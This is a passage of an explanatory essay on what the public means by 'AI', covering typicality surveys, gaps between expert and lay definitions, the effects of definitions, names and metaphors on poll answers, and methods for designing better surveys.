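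Fortuna and Gorbaniuk also looked at which examples people tended to rate alike, and the results suggest an explanation that fits the data better. Among professionals, the largest group consisted mainly of programs that work independently, such as recommendation algorithms and facial recognition. Among laypeople, the largest group mixed humanoid robots with a virtual therapist and a program that debates. The researchers call these "nature imitating systems" because they all do things we associate with living beings. If laypeople judge AI by how much it resembles a person, that would explain why a chatbot with no body ranks high and product recommendations rank last. The rule is imperfect, since people such as booksellers also make recommendations.

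### A spam filter, a thermostat, a feed and a robot

Four everyday examples show how far people's sense of what is typical AI can differ from what a system actually is. Nobody has asked the same people about all four, so the table below combines different surveys. It uses recommendations in place of a feed because they are the closest available substitute.

| Example | First association, 2026 | When researchers asked about it directly | Laypeople's typicality rating |
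|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No category of its own | 51% picked it as the email feature that uses AI (2022) | None |
| Thermostat | No category of its own | 13% of owners said theirs uses AI (2026) | None |
| Feed | Social media: 2% | Recommendations: 28% (2018), 64% (2022) | Video recommendations: 4.46 |
| Humanoid robot | Robots and science fiction: 8% | Social robots: 64% (2018) | 5.42 |

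The spam filter is the least typical example of AI among the four. Half of Pew's respondents identified it as AI in the quiz, but hardly anyone is likely to think of it first. Specialists count it as AI because a modern filter typically learns from examples of spam, but its users see only that the junk has gone.

Whether a thermostat uses AI depends on the thermostat. Kempton's interviewees had ones that were switches, and in a 2022 quiz Pew classed programming a thermostat as something that doesn't use AI. In 2026, Pew told thermostat owners that some models, including some from Google Nest, use AI to learn a household's heating and cooling patterns, and asked whether theirs did. Thirteen percent said yes, and 4% weren't sure. Two thermostats can look much the same and behave the same on most evenings, even though only one of them learns.

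The feed is the hardest case. Specialists would generally call it AI because it learns from behaviour, but the share of people who recognised recommendations as AI was 28% in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey and 64% in Pew Research Center's 2022 survey. We can't attribute the difference to growing knowledge, because the questions were so different. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents could tick any number of items on a list of ten, while Pew's had to pick the one right answer from four.

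The format of a survey question can substantially affect how many people identify fitness trackers as AI. In Pew's quiz, 68% knew that fitness trackers use AI, but the other options were thermometers, home COVID-19 tests and pulse oximeters, so respondents could have chosen correctly by elimination. When YouGov asked about fitness trackers without such alternatives the following year, only 46% said they were an example of AI.

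A humanoid robot looks like AI to almost everyone, but it may not be. At a trade fair, such a robot may be playing back a fixed series of movements, or a person in the next room may be steering it. Visitors will still say they saw AI, although a spam filter would fit most technical definitions better.

### Experts and officials

In 2019, Krafft, Young and colleagues asked 98 AI researchers whether each of six technologies was based on AI, without defining the term (*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, 2020).

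| Technology | Researchers who agreed at least somewhat |
|---|---|
| Siri | 93% |
| Automated licence plate readers | 80% |
| Software that compares police booking photos | 74% |
| Roomba robot vacuum | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

Experts agree on whether Siri and binoculars count as AI, but not on whether a robot vacuum cleaner does. They also tend to define the term differently from people who write policy. Only 18 of the researchers wrote a definition, and 13 of these described AI as a system that reasons correctly or achieves its goals, without requiring it to resemble a human. In a second survey of 86 researchers, 65% preferred an example definition of this kind. Krafft and colleagues then looked at 40 documents on AI policy and ethics from governments, companies and other organisations. Most of the definitions in them (57%) compared AI to human thought or behaviour.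 Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

Definitions of AI matter because officials have to decide which systems a rule covers. Krafft and colleagues mention earlier research in which city employees didn't regard licence plate readers as AI. If a city required a review of every AI system, these employees might leave out the plate readers, although four in five AI researchers would include them. A definition that emphasises human-like abilities makes this mistake more likely, since plate readers don't seem human-like.

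Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024), in *Reflection of its Creators*, found a smaller gap between experts and the public. They interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts, and concluded that the two groups saw AI in similar ways but described it slightly differently. Ideas about what makes humans special were central to both groups' views. This doesn't necessarily contradict Krafft and colleagues, because an expert can compare AI with people to say what it lacks, such as empathy, and still define AI without referring to people.

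The similarity may also come partly from who took part and what they discussed. Twenty of the 25 members of the public had at least a bachelor's degree, and none was 60 or older. Ethics was the other main theme in both groups, but the list of questions included "What does ethical AI mean to you?", so the topic was very likely to come up. The interviewers asked at the start what came to mind, but planned to ask for a definition only near the end, after questions about trust, privacy and the future. By then, many people would probably have defined AI differently than at the start.

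Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies, and that it has been a marketing term since McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a funding proposal to tie together various problems they wanted to work on. If Bender is right, respondents who disagree about what AI is aren't missing something that experts know.

The surveys support a weaker claim, that the category "AI" has unclear boundaries. That alone doesn't make it useless, since people get by with words like "furniture" and "weed". Polish professionals and laypeople agreed on the best example of AI, and the AI researchers in Krafft and colleagues' survey mostly agreed about five technologies out of six. But agreement about which things to call AI doesn't show that those things have anything important in common, and Bender denies that they do.

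### What a question about "AI" measures

When a poll asks whether AI does more good than harm, each answer depends on what the respondent takes "AI" to mean and what they think of it. The overall result can change because people have changed their opinion of chatbots, or because more of them now think of chatbots instead of robots. Readers can't tell which has happened from the percentage alone.

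For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the research firm Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 50% did. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had in mind when they answered. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, but others mentioned search, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

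Agreement differed more by whether people had thought about society as well as individuals. Among the 64% who thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed. Among the 36% who also thought about society, for example about jobs or privacy, only 31% did. Weighted by group size, these figures give about 51% overall, which matches the reported 50% apart from rounding. If news about layoffs raised the share who think about society from 36% to 60%, and opinion within each group stayed the same, overall agreement would fall to about 43% and headlines would say that Americans had turned against AI.

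An obvious weakness of the firm's evidence is that the interview came after the answer. People who had just said that AI has more drawbacks may have looked for reasons, and job losses are an easy one to find. Second Raven also has an interest in concluding that ordinary polls need interviews like its own. It says the split explains why an Ipsos poll found Americans evenly divided on AI's benefits while Pew found far more concern than excitement. But those polls asked different questions, and someone can easily think AI is useful on balance and still be more worried than excited.

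YouGov's polls give independent evidence that people's opinions of "AI" can differ from their opinions of particular kinds of AI. Of the respondents, 37% expected AI's overall effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, and 21% expected them to be mostly or entirely positive. Yet a majority expected AI translation tools to do more good than harm. People probably aren't thinking about translation when they hear "AI" without further explanation.

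Even people's answers about their own behaviour depend on what they take "AI" to mean. In Pew's 2026 survey, 36% of adults said they interact with AI at least several times a day, and 34% said less than several times a week. A retired teacher who checks her email, follows a route on her phone and scrolls through Facebook every day, but has never opened a chatbot, might be in the second group. If "AI" means ChatGPT to her, her answer is honest and correct, but it doesn't measure how many AI systems she uses.

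How much the ambiguity of "AI" matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Few people think of social media when they hear the term, so someone studying feeds would do better to ask about the posts that Facebook shows. But a campaign manager who wants to know how voters will react to a promise to "regulate AI" should use that phrase without explaining it. Voters will hear the same phrase in the campaign and may think of chatbots, robots or something else, so their mixed ideas of AI are part of what the manager needs to measure.

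## Whether defining AI for participants distorts their answers

Many researchers define AI before asking participants about it. The 1,330 US adults surveyed for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) first read that AI is the ability of computers to "learn and act like humans", for example by making decisions. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for people who campaign on the subject, recommends a drier definition, in which AI is a computer process for "identifying patterns in large amounts of data". Both definitions are defensible, but the first may make people think of a robot and the second of a bank's fraud checks.

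A primer is a definition or explanation that participants see before the questions begin. It creates a problem for research on folk beliefs because, in Norman's terms, the researcher wants to find out the participant's own model of a system, *M(t)*, but the primer first gives the participant part of an expert's account, *C(t)*.

### The argument against primers

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

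1. People have their own idea of what AI is before a study begins.
2. They act on that idea outside the study, for example when they vote.
3. A primer replaces or shifts the idea while they answer.
4. So answers given after a primer describe an idea that people may not use anywhere else.

Joan, a hypothetical voter, thinks of robots from films when she hears "AI". A researcher tells her that AI includes spam filters and film recommendations, then asks whether AI worries her. She says no. A month later, a candidate promises to "rein in AI". Joan thinks of robots again and votes for him, so her survey answer, though honest, did not predict her vote.

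Only 8% of respondents gave no answer to Pew's open question, which supports the claim that people have their own idea of AI. But the answers may be first associations rather than settled ideas. Some people may only have scattered headlines and films in mind, and a primer would mostly give them an idea of AI rather than replace one they already had.

The claim that people act on their idea of AI is weaker, because they mostly act on beliefs about particular products. A viewer can decide whether to watch a film Netflix suggests without wondering whether Netflix uses AI. A student who gives up ChatGPT after a bad answer is acting on her opinion of ChatGPT. The general idea matters mainly when people encounter the term "AI" in a campaign promise, on product packaging or on a hospital consent form. The argument is strong for research on those situations but much weaker for research on how people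 use social media feeds.

A primer may also fail to change what respondents think AI is. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) raises the possibility that some of its respondents pictured a more autonomous, general intelligence even after a primer about existing systems. Or the primer's effect may last, which would weaken the argument. If Joan remembers from then on that spam filters are AI, her answer does describe the idea she'll use later. But she seems unlikely to remember a sentence at the top of a questionnaire, given that Bill forgot a thermostat theory he had worked out himself.

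### The case for a definition

Suppose that 70 out of 100 people agree that the government should regulate AI more strictly. Thirty of them mean chatbots, 25 mean robots and 15 mean facial recognition cameras in the street. The poll reports 70% support, but there may be no single measure that even half of the 100 would support. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) call AI a "varied and shifting concept" in their review of public opinion research, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, and warn that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question. Defining AI for participants at least gives them all the same subject to answer about.

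Research on survey interviewing supports this. In *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (1997), Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad had people answer questions from US government surveys about invented situations. For example, someone who had bought a floor lamp might have to say whether they had bought household furniture. When interviewers could only repeat the question, people could interpret the same words differently, and they often got such doubtful cases wrong by the official definition. They did far better when interviewers could explain what the survey meant by "furniture", though the interviews took longer.

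This carries over well to factual questions about AI. If researchers want to know how many times a week people use AI, and they count recommendations and route planners, they have to tell people so. Otherwise people like the retired teacher who has never opened a chatbot may answer "never". By the researchers' definition they are wrong, and a short explanation would correct them. (A test of whether people know that Netflix uses AI is an exception, because the explanation may give away the answer, as AlgoSoc's introduction did.)

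Beliefs are different because there is no official answer. When Joan says that AI worries her, she means robots, and her answer is true. If researchers give her a definition that includes spam filters, they are asking her a different question.

Defenders of primers can reply that an answer is of little use if nobody knows what it is about, and that Joan will meet definitions outside surveys too. A law on AI has to specify which systems it covers, and a pollster who wants to know whether voters support a bill that covers recommenders should tell them that it does. This is a good reason to use a primer in a poll about the bill, but it doesn't help researchers who study folk theories, because they want to know what Joan believes before anyone explains the bill to her.

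### How the average can move when nobody's opinion does

The share of people who say they are concerned about AI depends on what they picture and on how concerned they are about it:

*C = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₃a₃ + …*

Here *C* is overall concern, each *s* is the share of respondents who picture a given technology, and each *a* is the proportion of those respondents who are concerned. The following numbers are invented.

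| What people picture | Proportion concerned | Share without a primer | Share with a primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Robots | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Recommenders | 25% | 0% | 50% |

Without a primer, 52% of participants are concerned (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 70%). With a primer that mentions recommenders, 35.5% are concerned (0.4 × 40% + 0.1 × 70% + 0.5 × 25%). A newspaper could report the first result as "most people fear AI" and the second as "only a third fear AI", although nobody has changed their mind about any technology.

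If the primer works on only a third of the people it would need to move, concern is 46.5%. This may be the worst result, because the figure mixes people's own ideas of AI with the researcher's definition, and nobody can tell what the mixture is unless the researcher asks what people pictured.

A primer can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose 70% of older people picture robots when they hear "AI" and 30% picture chatbots, while 10% of younger people picture robots and 90% chatbots. If, in both groups, robots concern 70% of those who picture them and chatbots concern 40%, then 61% of older people and 43% of younger people will say that AI concerns them. If a primer makes everyone think of chatbots, the figure is 40% in both groups. The researcher may conclude that age makes no difference, which is true of opinions about chatbots. But a candidate who promises to rein in AI would still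 do better with older voters, because voters hear the term without the primer.

These calculations assume that people who switch from one picture of AI to another feel the same as those who already had it, which is doubtful. People who think of robots first may be more anxious about technology in general. If half of those who switch from robots to recommenders are concerned about recommenders, rather than a quarter, concern in the first example falls to 43% instead of 35.5%. So a primer probably moves the average less than the simple formula suggests, but how much less would have to be measured.

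### One system under several names

Experiments that vary the word for a system show how easily people's idea of it changes, although changing the word isn't the same as defining the system. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, by Markus Langer and colleagues, reports two such experiments, mostly with British participants. In one, 397 people each answered questions about one of ten things, including "artificial intelligence", "an algorithm", "a computer program", "a robot" and "a sophisticated statistical model". They were told only its name.

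People thought artificial intelligence was more complex than a computer and less familiar than an algorithm. They thought humans had less control over it than over a computer program or a robot, and they attributed human qualities to it more than to most of the others. The name accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar people found the thing, but only 11% in how complex they found it.

Much of this is unsurprising, since a computer is more familiar than a statistical model. It shows that the terms mean different things to people, but not that people would judge the same system differently under another name. The name made no detectable difference when people judged whether the system would do 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness, better or worse than a human. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human led people to treat every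 term as simply "not a human".

The other experiment kept the system the same and varied its name. Its 622 participants read about an employee called Chris. In one version of the story, a system assigns Chris to check a machine part in a factory. In the other, it rates his work by analysing his calls with customers. Within each version, the text differed only in whether the decision came from a human manager or from the system under one of six names. The table gives the lowest and highest average ratings among the six names, on scales from 1 to 7.

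| Decision | Fairness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a maintenance job | 5.56 to 5.91 | 4.60 to 5.28 |
| Rating an employee's calls | 3.00 to 4.05 | 2.48 to 3.67 |

The task clearly mattered more than the name. But when people disliked what the system was doing, its name could move the average rating by more than a point. No name consistently improved ratings. Of the six, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings when the system judged Chris's calls and the worst when it gave him a maintenance job. A longer scale, with seven questions about whether the procedure was just, showed no effect of the name.

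Langer and colleagues also repeated part of an earlier study by Lee, in which participants trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign work. They got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". With the other four names, people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. The researchers conclude that word choice can determine whether a study confirms an earlier one.

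That is probably true, but this example is weaker than it looks, because Lee's result failed to reproduce with four names, and one of them was "algorithm", the word Lee had used. Something besides the word must have differed, such as the participants, the year or luck. Each version of the maintenance story had only about 45 readers. In groups of that size, some differences will be statistically significant and others won't, even if the true differences are the same.

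Names can affect what people do as well as what they say. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, compared "algorithm" with "chatbot" in two studies, with 115 and 568 participants. The tasks were predicting share prices and judging romantic attraction. In the larger study the researchers measured how far people followed advice with a standard score, the weight of advice:

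*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

People preferred an adviser called an "algorithm" to one called a "chatbot" and followed its advice more, for both kinds of task. The score for following advice is how far someone moves from their first guess towards the advice, divided by the gap between the two. Someone who first guesses that a share will cost $100, is told $140 and settles on $110 scores 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

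This supports the premise that people act on the idea a word brings to mind, at least when they know little else about the system. They may have had good reason to, because the two words gave them different information about the same advice. "Chatbot" suggests a program built for conversation, and it's sensible to doubt such a program's opinion of share prices.

The choice of word also affects how people feel about a technology. *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon, reports an experiment on anxiety in which 552 people viewed "computers" more favourably than "robots" or "new technologies".

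### A definition meant to change people's minds

The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit think tank, wanted a definition that would change how people think about AI. In its pilot survey, 250 people first defined AI in their own words and rated nine statements about it. After some unrelated questions, each person read one of five definitions, all about finding patterns or connections in large amounts of data, and rated the same statements again. FrameWorks found a significant change overall and concluded that seeing such a definition is enough to improve people's understanding of AI.

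The test partly scores people on the definition they have just read. One of the nine statements is that AI "is designed to search for patterns in data", which nearly repeats the definition. Another is that AI is "a computer process designed by humans", and two of the definitions begin by calling AI a computer process. A third is that AI can develop a consciousness, which some people rated after reading that AI has no consciousness like that of humans. Answers that match the definition show that people read it and were willing to go along with it.

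Other statements, such as that AI always gives accurate results, go beyond the definitions. FrameWorks reports that people became more likely to reject this one too. But everyone in the pilot read a definition, so there was no comparison group that answered the same questions twice without reading one. Someone who has already seen the statement that AI is *always* accurate may have thought of an exception by the second time.

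Only 21% of participants said that their understanding of AI had changed. Some of the others presumably knew the definition already, and some may not have noticed a change. Still, this doesn't suggest that a one-sentence definition replaces most people's own idea of AI.

FrameWorks also tested a longer definition, which adds that AI isn't aware or conscious like humans, and it had a more striking effect on fears of AI. In interviews and focus groups, people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might take over seemed reassured after reading it. FrameWorks welcomes this because it wants people to talk about bias and regulation instead. But a pollster who opened with this definition and then asked about losing control of AI would probably underestimate people's fear.

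The reassurance doesn't follow from the definition, either, because a system doesn't have to be conscious to do things that its makers can't stop. FrameWorks also warns that people who learn from the clause that AI lacks human awareness may conclude that it also lacks human bias.

To measure how a definition affects answers, researchers would have to give one to a random half of the participants, then ask everyone the same questions. FrameWorks ran a similar experiment in the first of three larger surveys, randomly assigning 1,557 adults to read one of six messages or none. Two of the messages were only definitions, but the methods supplement gives no results for those two groups. The guide says only that a definition alone didn't seem to be enough to make people see that AI can be biased. A published comparison with figures is hard to find, even though the question affects many polls.

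FrameWorks does give figures for some longer messages from its third survey, which 3,379 people took. Two of these messages combined the definition with a description of the people who choose the data, write the programs and check the results. Compared with reading nothing, they reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6%. These changes are small, given that people had to keep the message on screen for at least 30 seconds and then answered questions about what it had explained.

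### Tone and content

A primer can affect answers through its tone as well as its content. Critics of AI coverage often worry about language that makes machines sound human. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such language on 815 Americans, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Most read about either large language models or recommender systems, in one of two versions. Where the human-sounding version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

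The two versions had much the same effect. Hou and colleagues looked at 13 results, such as whether people thought AI would replace experts, whether humans might lose control of it and whom they held responsible for harm. When they combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 of them. The evidence was inconclusive on the other, which was whether people thought AI would equal human teachers.

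This wasn't because people ignored what they read. A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI and afterwards took a darker view of its effect on society. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but that result is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after the articles. Oddly, the evidence that the warnings made people more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

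So a researcher writing a primer should probably worry less about a verb like "thinks" than about which machines and dangers the primer mentions. The experiment doesn't show that primers in general are harmless, because both versions of each article were about the same technology. If the argument against primers is right, people who had just read about recommenders should be less worried about "AI" than people who had read about language models. Hou and colleagues tested whether the effect of the wording differed between the two technologies, not whether the topic itself affected worry. But they assigned the topics at random and have published their data, so somebody could check.

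A primer also differs from an article in that it defines a word for the questions that follow, rather than giving people reasons to change their minds. A respondent can accept for ten minutes that "AI" includes spam filters and answer accordingly, without believing anything new about robots.

### Definitions in surveys about machine minds

Surveys about whether machines have minds are especially sensitive to definitions, because the definition can suggest an answer. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports three waves of a US survey called AIMS. The survey defined "robots/AIs" as "intelligent entities built by humans", and gave robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving programs as examples. The definition covered machines that don't exist yet. Participants saw it at the start and on every page that used the term.

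In a separate wave in 2023, other participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to answer some of the same questions about large language models. The survey defined these models as algorithms that recognise, summarise and generate text.

| Mental ability | Robots/AIs | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 36.8 | 32.7 |
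| Having feelings | 36.5 | 31.9 |

People attributed less of a mind to language models than to other machines on every measure. That may be what they believe, or the definitions may have influenced their answers, since one begins with "intelligent entities" and the other with "algorithms". The survey can't separate these explanations because the name and the definition changed together. Every group saw a definition, so the survey also can't show which figure is closer to what people thought beforehand.

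Anthis and colleagues defined only a few terms, and did so as simply as possible, to make the survey less taxing and to limit how much the particular wording affected answers. They left terms such as "AI video game characters" undefined, and say that people's differing interpretations are part of the public opinion they want to measure. Defining "sentience" does little harm, because many people rarely use the word. Defining "robots/AIs" is riskier, because most people already have some idea of AI that a definition could override.

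Pictures can also define AI for participants. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 US adults in April 2026 about machines that respond to social situations. Participants first read definitions of "AI agent" and "social intelligence" and looked at pictures of chatbots and robots. The researchers chose robots that didn't look like toys and that people in earlier research had rated as competent. Participants then answered an open question about what had made an agent they had used seem socially intelligent, or what would convince them that an agent was.

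Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that the answers aren't "entirely unprompted". This hardly matters for much of the survey, because people need to know that a hospital robot is meant to give directions before they can say whether they would welcome it. But the open question would have been more informative if it had come before the pictures, when participants might have thought of something the pictures didn't show.

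### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask participants what they think AI is before giving them a definition. FrameWorks did this in its pilot, so the wording of its definition didn't affect the participants' own. Some described AI as a copy of human intelligence, others as a kind of computation and others as a sentient being. Asking first takes almost no extra effort, but if answers change after the definition, the change is hard to interpret. Some people will stick to their first answer to seem consistent, and others will take the definition as a hint that they should change their answer. Researchers could measure how much answers change anyway by having a second group answer twice without a definition.

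Researchers can also vary the definition at random, as *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* suggests. Zhang and Dafoe partly did this in 2018. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, each of their respondents read a definition with five example applications picked at random from a list of 14, so no single set of examples influenced everybody. If support for AI is similar across versions, the result is robust to the choice of definition. Otherwise, the pollster should publish the range instead of one figure.

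One of the randomly assigned groups should get no definition. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 52% to 35.5%, as in the example above, a study would need about 140 people with the primer and 140 without. Detecting a five-point drop would take nearly 1,600 people in each group. A survey the size of Pew's, with more than 5,000 respondents, could do this by splitting its sample for a single question.

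Naming a concrete system avoids much of this problem. Anthis and colleagues asked how much moral concern people should show for 11 kinds of machine, on a scale from 1 to 5. Averages ran from 2.46 for video game characters to 3.43 for exact digital copies of human brains, with "complex language algorithms" at 2.90. A single question about AI would have hidden these differences. But even concrete names bring their own associations, as the preference for an "algorithm" over a "chatbot" shows. Langer and colleagues think telling people how a system works and how accurate it is would weaken the effect of its name, though they haven't tested this.

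Concrete questions also can't replace the general one, because they show how people feel about each technology but not which one they think of when a politician says "AI". To find that out, researchers have to ask people what they pictured, and they should ask after the main question so that the follow-up can't influence the answer.

Second Raven did this with its AI interviewer. Among people who had thought only about individuals, 10% disagreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of those who had also thought about society. The latter group mentioned jobs most often.

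This finding complicates both sides of the argument about primers because, according to Second Raven, whether people thought about personal or social effects mattered more than which technology they pictured. A definition that lists technologies wouldn't remove that difference, since two people can both think of ChatGPT while one is thinking of her emails and the other of her nephew's job. The list might even bias the answers, because conveniences such as spam filters and film recommendations may lead people to think about their own lives rather than about society.

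Using these methods together would also test the share-times-attitude formula. Researchers would ask one group whether AI concerns them, without defining it, and then ask what they had pictured. They would ask a second random group how concerned they are about chatbots, robots, recommenders and so on. Multiplying the share of the first group who pictured each technology by the second group's concern about it, then adding the results, would predict the first group's overall concern. If the prediction is 52% and the real figure is about the same, what people picture probably explains most of the answer. If the real figure is 65%, people who picture a technology may be more worried about it than the general public is, or the word "AI" may worry people in a way that no particular technology does.

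Researchers who still need a primer can test it first. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI and found that in 38 of them, the researchers got no feedback from participants while designing the study. A dozen short interviews would be enough to catch the worst problems. The interviewer would show people the definition and ask what it brings to mind, to find out whether "patterns in large amounts of data" makes them think of a recommender, a robot or nothing.

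## How the public's picture of AI has changed

A primer can change what people mean by "AI" for the length of a survey. New products and news coverage can change it for years, which makes long-term trends in opinion hard to interpret. Suppose a yearly survey asks people whether AI is more like a person or more like a machine, and the share who say "a person" rises from 20% to 30%. At least three things could have happened (the numbers are invented):

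- People revised a belief. One in eight of those who used to say "a machine" now says "a person".
- The population of users changed. The survey covers only chatbot users, and their number has doubled. The old users answer as before, but 40% of the new ones say "a person".
- "AI" came to name something else. In both years, 40% of those who think of chatbots say "a person", and so do 10% of those who think of other software. But the share who think of chatbots has risen from one third to two thirds.

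People have changed their minds about a technology only in the first case, and even then their earlier view may have been right at the time. Companies keep changing how their chatbots write, so someone who found ChatGPT stiff in 2023 and friendly in 2024 may have been right both times.

The three changes can also happen together. Someone who tries ChatGPT for the first time becomes a user, may start to think of ChatGPT when he hears "AI", and may decide that AI is friendlier than he had thought. To separate the changes, researchers need to question the same people repeatedly, find out which of them use AI, and either ask what they have in mind when they hear "AI" or name the same system every time. Most studies do only one or two of these.

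### Twelve months of metaphors

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, tracked Americans' ideas about AI through the metaphors they use for it. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they surveyed 12,933 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They surveyed about 1,000 different people a month, but lost four of the sixteen months to technical problems. The monthly samples matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age to within half a percentage point, although Prolific's participants are typically unrepresentative in age and education, as Hou and colleagues point out.

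The researchers asked participants, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had them complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They didn't define AI, and they told participants that there were no wrong answers. One person wrote that AI is like a professor "because it always has the answer", and another called it a distorted mirror. The researchers removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's answers, which left 11,790.

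A program then grouped similar answers into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors" that cover 90% of the answers.

| Trend over the period | Metaphors, with their share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Grew | Assistant 8%, robot 8%, child 4%, teacher 3%, friend 2%, god 1% |
| Shrank | Search engine 9%, computer 7%, library 5%, mirror 4%, synthesizer 3% |
| No clear trend | Tool 10%, brain 10%, future shaper 5%, genie 4%, lifeform 2%, animal 2%, unexplored realm 2%, folklore character 1%, thief 0.5% |

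"Synthesizer" covers anything that combines materials into something new, such as a painter. The metaphors that became more common mostly compare AI to people or human-like beings, while those that became less common mostly compare it to things. If none of the 20 had really changed, about one would still have shown a significant trend by chance. Eleven showed one, so most of these trends are probably real.

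### How a program scored the metaphors

Cheng and colleagues also wanted to know how human-like, warm and competent the metaphors made AI seem. For human-likeness, they used a language model that fills in missing words. It replaces "AI" in a sentence with a pronoun, and the score compares the probabilities:

*A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) ÷ P(it)]*

Suppose the sentence is "AI is a teacher", and the model gives "he" a probability of 0.30, "she" 0.20 and "it" 0.10. "He" and "she" together are five times as probable as "it", so the score, which is the logarithm of that ratio, is above zero and the metaphor counts as human-like. For "AI is a calculator", "it" would be much more probable than "he" and "she" together, and the score would be below zero.

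To score each metaphor for warmth, another program turned it into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The program then measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether that meaning was closer to words people associate with warmth or with coldness. The researchers scored competence the same way.

Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. These are relative changes, so a share that started at 20% would have ended at about 27%. The warmth figure is harder to interpret because warmth is scored from −1 to 1, where a small rise from 0.05 to 0.07 is a 40% increase.

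Automatic scores also measure people's beliefs imperfectly. The program scored "It grinds my gears" as warm, along with an answer describing a computer that predicts the next word and has no understanding. It scored "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Even a correct score can mislead, since a woman who compares AI to a teacher may mean only that it answers her questions. But the program made the same kinds of mistakes every month, so those mistakes probably didn't produce the trends. This makes the direction of the changes more reliable than their size.

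The fall in competence may reflect a change in which metaphors people chose rather than a lower opinion of AI's abilities. Three of the four metaphors with the highest competence scores, "computer", "synthesizer" and "search engine", became less common. If someone who would have written "computer" in 2023 wrote "friend" in 2024, the average would fall even if that person thought AI had become more capable.

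### Did people change their minds?

The metaphors can't show that any individual's view of AI changed, because each month's participants were different people. Changes in the samples' age or education can't explain the trends, since the researchers kept that mix the same. But a growing number of people had used chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT in July 2023, 23% in early 2024 and 34% a year later. People who have chatted with an AI system may describe it differently from people who have only read about AI.

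The meaning of "AI" may also have changed. Respondents were given no definition, so someone in May 2023 could have been thinking of clever software in general, and someone in August 2024 of ChatGPT. This would explain why "assistant" became a more common metaphor and "computer" a less common one. It is a weaker explanation for "search engine", because some people who chose that metaphor were clearly already thinking of chatbots. One wrote that it was as "if google pretended to be a human". If people like this later chose other metaphors, they probably did revise their idea of chatbots.

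The way companies and journalists write about AI could also have contributed. Hou and colleagues found that human-sounding language had little effect in a single session, but note that the effect may be larger when people encounter it over months.

### Metaphors, groups and trust

The metaphors differed between groups, and so did trust in AI.

| Group | Their metaphors, compared with everyone else's | Metaphors they used more often | Trust in AI |
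|---|---|---|---|
| Women and non-binary people | More human-like, less warm, less competent | Robot, genie | Lower |
| Non-white people | More human-like, warmer, more competent | Genie, god | Higher |
| People aged about 38 and over | More human-like, less competent | Friend | Higher |

Men more often chose "teacher", "search engine" and "computer". White participants also chose "search engine" more often, and people under 38 more often chose "search engine", "genie", "mirror", "animal" and "child". Willingness to use AI followed the same pattern as trust.

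Cheng and colleagues were surprised by the results for race and age, since earlier research had found that race made no difference and that older people trusted AI less. The age result may not apply to older Americans in general, because older people who take surveys on Prolific are probably more at ease with computers than most people their age. The comparison also puts 40-year-olds and 80-year-olds in the same group.

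Gender, ethnicity, age, the date and people's use of AI tools together explained 12% of the variation in trust in AI. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence explained another 6%, which left most of the variation unexplained. Use of AI tools was the best single predictor, followed by warmth and competence. People who wrote "brain" or "god" trusted AI more than others did. People who wrote "thief" trusted it much less, though there were only 57 of them.

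People's metaphors for AI could affect how much they trust it, or the reverse. Participants also gave their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so calling AI a thief, for example, could have lowered the trust they then reported. Seeing AI as human-like doesn't seem to create much trust by itself. It predicted trust only weakly, and women trusted AI less than men did even though their metaphors were more human-like.

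### Pew's question and its missing preamble

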